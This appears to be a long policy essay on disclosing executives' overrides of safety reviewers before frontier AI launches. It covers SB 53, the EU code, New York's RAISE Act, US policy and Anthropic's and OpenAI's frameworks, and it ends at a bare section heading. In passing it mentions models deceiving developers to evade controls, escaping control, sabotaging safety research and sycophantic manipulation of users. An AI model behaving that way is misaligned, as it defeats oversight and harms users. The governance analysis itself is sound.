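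Officials do hold back, however. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) found that they appeared to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, and that their incentives to protect public money were weak compared with the daily job of satisfying ministers. The auditors drew on about 300 of their earlier reports, but also on their own perceptions from working across the civil service (National Audit Office, *Accountability for Taxpayers money summary*, 2016). Higgins, an executive at the audit office, argued in *Challenging ministers is still seen as damaging to a civil servant’s career* (2016) that permanent secretaries need better incentives to speak up.

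In May 2016 the Public Accounts Committee complained of "too many examples" of officials letting poor-value schemes continue unchallenged (Brecknell, 2016, *Publish accounting officers’ concerns on risky policies, say MPs*). One example was public funding for Kids Company, a children's charity. After years of grants, the Cabinet Office's top official did ask ministers for a direction in June 2015, over a further £3 million. Ministers gave the direction, and the charity closed that August.

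In these accounts, officials mostly fear the minister, who hears the objection whether or not anyone publishes it. Publication may make the minister angrier, because a public objection is more embarrassing, but keeping directions secret would not remove the main reason officials stay silent. If safety reviewers are similar, a company that hides their objections from the board to protect frank advice may gain little frankness, because they most fear the executive, who already has the memo.

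Directions also give officials a reason to speak up. An accounting officer answers personally for bad spending, so a written order moves much of the blame to the minister. Safety reviewers have a similar motive, since a dated record shows who wanted to stop a launch that later did harm. Their motive is weaker because Parliament does not question them in person and a company can dismiss them long before the record becomes useful.

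Since 2016 British practice has relied less on officials volunteering objections. The National Audit Office had recommended that accounting officers give assurance on the record before key decisions. HM Treasury now requires them to assess every project in the government's major projects portfolio against the four tests and to publish a summary. An official who must assess every project attracts less attention by expressing doubts about one. The same should hold for reviewers who must state their confidence at every launch, including the ones they support.

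### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, provides the best evidence on how disclosure affects internal debate. Its rate-setting committee consists of up to seven governors in Washington and the 12 presidents of regional reserve banks, five of whom vote at any one time. Staff taped the committee's meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In autumn 1993, with the committee under pressure from Congress, members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts going back to 1976. The committee soon agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years.

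This accident lets researchers compare what members said when they thought no outsider would ever see their exact words with what they said once they knew the public would.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to code whether each member voiced disagreement with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. They studied speech rather than votes because the Federal Reserve already published the votes, and members who argued against a proposal often voted for it anyway. After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement. Meade and Stasavage attribute this to members' concern for their reputations, since an expert who dissents in public and turns out to be wrong looks less competent than one who was wrong along with everyone else.

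A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because any of three other changes might have made the meetings more agreeable. The economy changed in the mid-1990s, some members left, and in February 1994 the Federal Reserve began announcing its rate changes on the day it made them.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) separated the effect of publicity from that of changes in the economy by comparing members with different amounts of experience. Publicity should affect newcomers more than long-serving members, because newcomers still have reputations to make, while a change in the economy should affect both groups about equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that newcomers raised six topics per meeting before disclosure and nine after it, while long-serving members went from six to seven. The estimated effect of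 publicity on newcomers, relative to the others, is (9 − 6) − (7 − 6), or two topics.

To measure what members talked about, Hansen and his colleagues used software that groups words into topics by how often they occur together. They applied it to meetings from Greenspan's whole chairmanship, 1987 to 2006, and analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members first describe the state of the economy, in remarks they can prepare at home. They then debate what to do about interest rates, which requires them to respond to one another.

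Publicity led newer members to cover more topics and use more figures in the discussion of the economy, which suggests that they had prepared more thoroughly. But it also made them more conformist in the debate on interest rates, where they took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to the subjects that Greenspan raised.

Hansen and his colleagues then asked which effect mattered more. They measured a speaker's influence by whether other members later took up the topics that speaker had raised. They found that newer members became more influential after 1993, including over Greenspan, and concluded that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. However, greater influence on the discussion does not show that the committee set better interest rates, and a well-prepared speaker can influence colleagues without voicing the most awkward doubt.

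If safety reviewers respond in the same way, a company that expects disclosure will get more careful written reviews but less open discussion in meetings. That would be tolerable when the decisive evidence is a test result that somebody can write up in advance, but bad when the danger comes to light only because someone keeps asking questions, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch. The two effects suggest disclosing the written recommendation and keeping the discussion that produced it private.

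A rule on overrides should also chill debate less than the transcripts did. The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its meetings, with speakers named, whereas the rule would expose only a recommendation that an executive had rejected. If that recommendation is disclosed to a board, the public may never see it. But rate-setters serve fixed terms and the chairman cannot simply dismiss them, while most safety reviewers work for the person they might contradict. The studies establish the direction of the effects much better than their likely size in a company. They also don't test private notice, because the committee's members were reacting to publication.

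A five-year delay did not prevent conformity, so publishing an override 30 days after a launch instead of 30 days before it would probably do little to protect frankness. Reviewers presumably fear that people will read their words with their names attached, however late. Those who favour later disclosure to protect frank advice would do better to argue for a narrower audience or anonymity.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

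Disclosure can also affect how honest an adviser is. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested what happens when advisers reveal a conflict of interest. Some volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, acting as advisers, could study the jar closely before suggesting a figure. The estimators earned more for accuracy.

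The experiment had three versions. In the first, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the second, they earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimator did not know this. The third used the same payments as the second, but the estimator was told about them.

Advisers suggested about $16 on average when their interests matched the estimator's, about $20 when they had a hidden conflict, and about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off and their advisers better off.

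Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

Both reactions are plausible in a launch dispute. Reviewers who think the board regards them as alarmists might report a risk they estimate at 5% as 15%, expecting the directors to divide by three. An executive with a bonus at stake might feel that telling the board about an override fulfills the duty of care, and become more willing to override next time. Directors, like the estimators, could discount the executive's account too little.

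But disclosing an override can tell a board more than the experiment's disclosure told the estimators. They learned that their adviser had a motive to mislead them, but nothing more about the coins. A board that receives the reviewers' own recommendation learns something about the model from people who examined it closely, and can compare that with the executive's account, as if the estimators had heard from a second adviser with different incentives. The volunteers also played for small sums and had no reputation to protect, whereas an executive who misleads a board will usually face the same directors at the next launch.

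The result applies more directly to a company that discloses only that its safety reviewers are employees who own its shares. Readers of such a notice know they should trust the review less, but cannot tell how much less.

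## What AI laws and codes require, and when

The FDA must publish its reviewers' disagreements within 48 hours of approving a drug. The main American and European rules for frontier models don't require developers to do the same. Developers must report a model's risks at about the time of launch, but they can often do that without mentioning that an executive rejected the reviewers' advice. The European Union comes closest to requiring that disclosure, because companies that follow its code of practice must explain to a regulator how they decided to go ahead with a model.

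The last column of this table is interpretation, since none of the texts mentions overrides.

| Instrument | What the developer provides | To whom, and when | Maximum penalty | Must an override appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public, at or before deployment | $1 million per violation | Arguable |
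| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | A full risk report, including how the company decided to proceed | The EU's AI Office, by market launch or up to 15 business days later | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the Act, whichever is higher | Probably |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public, at or before deployment | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Arguable |
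| US Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days before release to selected partners | None, because taking part is voluntary | No |

### What California requires at launch

SB 53 was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

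The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The law's reporting rules therefore don't apply if an executive overrides reviewers who object that a chatbot flatters unhappy users, even if the objection is sound.

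Section 22757.12 contains the main duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the law does not specify who decides or what happens if the reviewers object. Each company sets its own rule on this, which the law then makes binding. OpenAI's framework lets leadership reject the advisory group's recommendation, so an override there would not necessarily break the law. The same decision could be illegal at a company whose framework promised never to launch without its reviewers' consent, which gives such a company a legal reason to remove the promise. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

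The launch itself triggers a transparency report. "Before, or concurrently with," deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
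- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework.

A system card can serve as the report. Neither list includes reviewers' recommendations or an executive's reasons for rejecting them. Because the report may appear at the same time as the model, even a very frank one might come too late to prevent the launch.

A separate rule covers models that employees use before launch. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. A model could therefore go from internal use to public launch between two summaries.

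### What counts as deployment

SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving the model to a third party whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it does not count. Outside testers and the company's own staff can therefore have a model for weeks before the report is due.

A preview for a few hundred paying customers probably counts as deployment, but some early-access schemes are harder to classify. Anthropic released Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and announced an expansion to about 200 in June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. This looks like deployment if those organisations mainly used Mythos to examine their own software, but not if they were mainly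 evaluating the model.

The definition leaves a gap when a launch has several stages. If reviewers approve only a preview and an executive later releases the model to everyone, the transparency report was already due at the preview. The wider release requires a new report only if the company has substantially modified the model, so the company might not have to publish anything when the executive overrides the reviewers.

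### When silence could mislead

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The ban also covers large developers' statements about whether they have followed their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It does not define "materially" or mention omissions, so how it applies to overrides is a matter of interpretation.

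A system card that gives accurate test results and does not discuss the launch decision would be the easiest to defend, because it makes no claim about the reviewers. If the advisory group found the safeguards inadequate and the card states that the group "reviewed the safeguards before launch", the statement is true, but most readers would conclude that the group was satisfied. A prosecutor could reasonably call that misleading. If the card claims that the company's experts judged the safeguards sufficient, the claim is false.

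The good-faith exception protects an executive's statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. An executive who sincerely thinks the reviewers are wrong can write in good faith that the risk is low. Whether the statement was also reasonable depends on what the executive knew, and a contrary memo from the company's own specialists would make that harder to show. A written record of the executive's reasons would help the defence, as it would under a rule of later disclosure.

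Another argument is that the report must include the reviewers' verdict even if nothing else in it is misleading. The law calls for the "results" of risk assessments that the company conducts under its framework, but does not define an assessment. If the framework has a panel judge whether the safeguards are adequate, a verdict of "inadequate" looks like a result. The company's lawyers would presumably answer that the tests were the assessment and the panel only advised on what to do about them. Much would depend on the wording of the framework, which each company writes for itself.

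A developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, but not to avoid embarrassment. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. However, if a company never included the objection in its report, it has no redaction to explain.

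### After an incident in California

The duty to report incidents is unlikely to reveal an override either. A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already occurred. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

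Launching over a reviewer's objection is not a reportable event. When an event does qualify, the report covers its date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, so a developer could report an event without mentioning that its reviewers had predicted it.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under these rules, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The penalties also apply to a company that breaks its own framework, so writing a strict framework is riskier than writing a vague one.

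### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale attacks and loss of control. Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, X has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has refused to sign.

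Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must add protections, reassess the risks, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. This makes an override harder than in California, but an executive who disagrees with the reviewers can still determine that the risk is acceptable, unless the company's framework leaves that judgement to the reviewers.

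The company must then justify its conclusion in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins used
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- a description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

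Of all the provisions in these instruments, the last item comes closest to covering an override. An honest description of how the decision was made could hardly omit that the reviewers had opposed it. But the code expressly mentions only input from outsiders, such as external evaluators. A company might therefore write that its chief executive decided "after considering the advisory group's recommendation" without saying what it was, so the regulator would have to ask. Under the code, signatories are to read its provisions in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours the fuller description.

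The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company can take up to 15 business days longer if the office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must still send an interim report without delay, including its reasons for proceeding. In the earlier invented timeline, where the executive rejects the advice on day -7, the AI Office would receive the explanation at about launch (day 0) and the technical evidence by about day +21.

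The company must send the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories must publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it need not explain how the company reached its decision.

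### Other European records of an override

A regulator that suspects an override has other ways to find out. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and give this information to the AI Office on request. At least once a year after launch, they must also assess how well they have followed their frameworks, including any departures and the reasons for them. That assessment would cover a launch that broke the framework, but not an override that the framework permits.

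The AI Office learns of changes to a framework much sooner than the public does in California. Signatories must send the office an updated framework within five business days of approving it, with an explanation of what they changed and why. If a company relaxes a safety standard three weeks before a launch, the office should therefore hear of it about two weeks before the launch. It would know about the lower standard, but not necessarily that reviewers had objected to the model under the old one.

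European incident reports also cover more than California's. The company must file the first report within two to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm, and that report must describe the chain of events that led to the incident. If the company had skipped a safeguard its reviewers insisted on, and its absence contributed to the harm, the override would arguably be one of those events, but the report would come only after someone had been hurt or a system had failed.

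### The first months of European enforcement

The obligations on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, so to fine a company that concealed an override, the Commission would have to show that the company had also broken the Act.

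The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after launch. The Commission has not named the companies that received these. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

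The AI Office could use such a request to ask how a company decided to launch a model. The company would risk a fine if its reply were incorrect, incomplete or misleading, so omitting an override from the reply would be riskier than omitting it from a system card. The office would first need a reason to ask. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, expects the office to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

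The EU has postponed some other parts of the Act. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those in regulated products, will start in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the duties on frontier models.

### New York from January 2027

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so no developer has had to comply yet.

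The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53 word for word. It requires the same transparency report at or before deployment, allows the same 30 days to publish changes to a framework, and bans misleading statements with the same exception. Because it shares this wording, it leaves the same uncertainty about overrides.

New York gives developers less time to report a critical safety incident. They have 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. They must still report an imminent danger to life within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

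Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and does not cover safety decisions. It lasts for two years.

For overrides, the act's most important difference may be its rulemaking power, which nobody has used yet. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Even without a new law, the office could perhaps require developers to report overrides. A developer might challenge such a rule as going beyond the act, but the act's list of possible requirements is expressly not exhaustive.

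### No federal duty to give notice

As of early December 2026, no US federal law or order requires a developer to notify anyone before it releases a frontier model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, created a voluntary scheme. Agencies use a classified test, which emphasises hacking ability, to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft provided for 90 days. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

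The arrangement resembles a standstill period, but the government receives a model, not the reviewers' opinion of it. Federal testers might find the same fault themselves, particularly if it concerns cybersecurity, but they would be less likely to learn that an executive had dropped a safeguard or that reviewers had run out of time. The White House finalised the details in August but still had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check whether participants must hand over anything more.

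Participation may be less voluntary than it appears. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* suggests that companies with government contracts may find it an unofficial requirement. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, the leading American developers had also agreed to early testing with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

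Congress has not passed any of the several bills before it, including a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Some of the bills could weaken state rules as well as add federal ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A December 2025 executive order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The original version of the House's FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk transparency and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said in November that a revised version would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

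### Reviewers who go to the authorities

An authority may still learn of an override before launch if a reviewer reports it. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and this describes most safety reviewers at a frontier developer. The company may not punish them for taking information to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and it may not use a contract to silence them. They can report an override as soon as it happens, without waiting for the launch.

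If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their being punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the employer's conduct would frighten other employees.

But an override qualifies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the transparency law. A reviewer who thinks the chance of disaster has risen from 1% to 3% may struggle to decide whether that danger is specific and substantial enough. If the framework allows overrides and the system card is accurate, there may be no violation to report. The section's list of protected recipients omits journalists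 and the public, and its definition covers employees, so it is unclear whether outside contractors are protected.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for the same kinds of concern. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. A reviewer's objection could therefore reach the board without going through the chief executive who overrode it. But if reports are shared only quarterly, directors might not see one filed a week before launch until nearly three months after the launch.

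In the EU, engineers, contractors and compliance staff with inside knowledge of a general-purpose model can report to the AI Office through a secure inbox. According to Help Net Security, they can remain anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. The office's ordinary complaints tool would not help them, because it requires identification and excludes the duties on general-purpose models. Anonymity also offers less protection when only a few people have seen the document being reported. The European code lists a policy of not retaliating against people who inform the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture, not as a separate duty.

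New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so safety reviewers there must rely on general employment law. Whistleblowing anywhere depends on an employee willing to risk their career and an official who can act before the launch. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general sue for penalties but does not grant the power to suspend a launch.

### Complaints about launches

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched it without safeguards that its own framework required for such models, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving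 its developers or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a high cybersecurity risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card released with the model. Its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project answered that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch.

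California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the episode did not establish whether OpenAI had broken the law. By the company's account, there was also no override, because the advisory group supported OpenAI's finding. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI because it could compare two public documents, the framework and the system card. When a framework permits an override, the two documents may not conflict, and a watchdog would have little evidence to use.

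Plaintiffs who accuse OpenAI of ignoring its own staff have instead relied on older, more general laws. Seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 alleged that it released GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, too early and despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of suppressing internal safety warnings, among other things. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* summarises the case, which rests on consumer protection and common law. These are allegations, and a warning from staff is not always a formal recommendation against launch.

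In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal memos that a transparency report need not include. But a lawsuit is a slow way to learn of an override. The California plaintiffs sued about eighteen months after GPT-4o's launch, seeking damages for deaths and other harm.

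## What AI developers promise in their own policies

The wording of a company's safety framework can determine who is told of an override and whether it breaks California law. Until 2026, Anthropic promised to tell its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust about a decision to proceed before acting on it, but it no longer makes that promise. OpenAI's board has stronger powers over a launch, but OpenAI now promises the board fewer documents than it did in 2023.

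### Anthropic's earlier promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) based launch decisions on staff reports. Staff tested a model and argued in a Capability Report that it was still well short of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. If they could not show this, Anthropic had to add stronger protections, and staff argued in a Safeguards Report that these were good enough. Both kinds of report included deployment recommendations for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy. These two made the final decision.

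Under Anthropic's policy, those who decided to go ahead had to share the decision with the board and the Trust "before moving forward", along with the report and any feedback from colleagues and outside experts. Both bodies would therefore have learned of an override, and seen the reviewers' recommendation, while they could still object. But Anthropic set no minimum interval, so an email on the morning of the launch would have been enough. The policy also gave neither body a vote on the launch, so directors who objected would have had to rely on their ordinary authority over the chief executive.

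Executives also had less room to override a review under Anthropic's earlier policy. If staff could not show that the protections met the standard, Anthropic had to restrict the model and, in the worst case, withdraw it or delete its weights. Even before Anthropic gave up this commitment in 2026, a footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without comparable protections, provided that the company acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

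### From "before moving forward" to "promptly"

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, replaces the reports on single models with Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Each one covers all of the company's public models and its riskier internal ones as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

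Staff with relevant expertise draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weak reasoning and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the deployments that depend on it. After they approve the report, they must "promptly" share their decisions, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Trust.

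Anthropic no longer promises to give notice before moving forward. Its changelog lists no change to this step in versions 3.1 to 3.4, so the February rewrite almost certainly removed the promise. If the two executives approved a report on Monday, launched a model on Wednesday and told the board on Friday, that would have broken version 2.2 but would probably count as prompt under version 3.4. "Prompt" is stricter than the "timely" notice that American presidents owe Congress for covert action, but neither word sets a specific time limit.

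The internal feedback has to accompany the report to the board, so a colleague who writes that the safeguards are too weak can expect the directors to see it. But version 3.4 has no step at which staff formally recommend for or against a deployment. Instead, colleagues criticise a draft that explains whether the benefits justify the risks. If the executives then rewrite the draft's conclusion, an outsider would struggle to tell whether they had overridden a recommendation or edited a draft.

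### Launches between reports

This procedure may not cover a model released between two Risk Reports. When Anthropic launches a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model. But it is required to share internal feedback with the board only for Risk Reports, not for these separate analyses.

If Anthropic published a report on March 1 and launched a model on March 20, the next report might not be due until September 1, more than five months after the launch. The board would probably learn of the launch much sooner, because directors follow major products and the Trust gets regular briefings on testing and safeguards. It might even have known beforehand, if the March report had covered the planned launch. In either case, the board might not be told about an objection.

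When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or report noteworthy departures, generally in its next Risk Report. For example, a report might say that Anthropic vets every customer who gets a model version with weaker filters. If an executive later waived the vetting for one large client against the reviewers' advice, Anthropic would have to disclose the waiver within about six months, but only if it thought the waiver noteworthy. It could keep the reviewers' objection private.

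Anthropic promises a fuller account of its internal launches. Each Risk Report must revisit the company's decisions since the previous report to use risky models internally, explain how Anthropic made them, and consider whether they still look reasonable given new information. This comes close to the dated record that supporters of later disclosure want, but the executives who made the decisions also approve the account of them.

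In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed lapses under its policy, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk. Lapses like these are easy for a company to admit, so the disclosure is weak evidence of how Anthropic would report an executive overruling staff about a serious danger.

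### When the board and Trust must approve

Anthropic's current policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Version 2.2 did not give them this power. If marginal risk plays a partial role, which is the trigger GovAI described, the company only has to analyse its competitors and explain how they affected its reasoning.

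This veto is a weaker check on executives who reject their reviewers' warning than on those who accept it. Suppose staff conclude that a model is very dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need approval if they agree but want to go ahead because rivals would cause the harm anyway, whereas they need nobody's approval if they conclude that the risk is low, since they then don't have to rely on that argument.

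The Trust gained most of its other powers over Risk Reports in version 3.2, on April 29, 2026. It has a right to briefings and to an outside review on request, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each determine that the omissions go that far.

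A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. It receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks it to comment publicly within 30 days. If the board received a report on the day of a launch, the review could appear 37 days after the launch. Anthropic hopes eventually to have these reviews completed before the board sees the report. The policy entitles reviewers to the almost unredacted report but not to the internal feedback, where an employee's objection is most likely to be.

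The Trust's ability to resist management depends partly on company law. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees. A special class of shares lets the trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The shares also entitle them to advance notice of certain key company actions, though probably not of a routine model launch.

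In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust's most dependable power over a disputed launch may be to call for an outside review and ask that it be made public.

### What an outside reviewer added

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an outside review of the part of the August 2026 report on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's text, but METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

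The policy's threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI itself. In its public report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

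"Less than two" was accurate, but readers would have taken it differently if they had known the figure was 1.97. The dispute was over a measurement and did not involve an override, but it shows that someone who sees the private evidence can correct a public statement that is true but incomplete. However, METR published its review on November 5, about three months after the report.

Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold after all, based on its expected future models and overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, said Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has no "highly capable" model yet and that compulsory outside review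 has not begun.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They could notice before a launch that an executive had dismissed the safety reviewers' advice, whereas an organisation that reviews a report twice a year could not. Whether this led to disclosure would depend largely on whom the evaluators are allowed to tell.

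### Relaxing the standard before a launch

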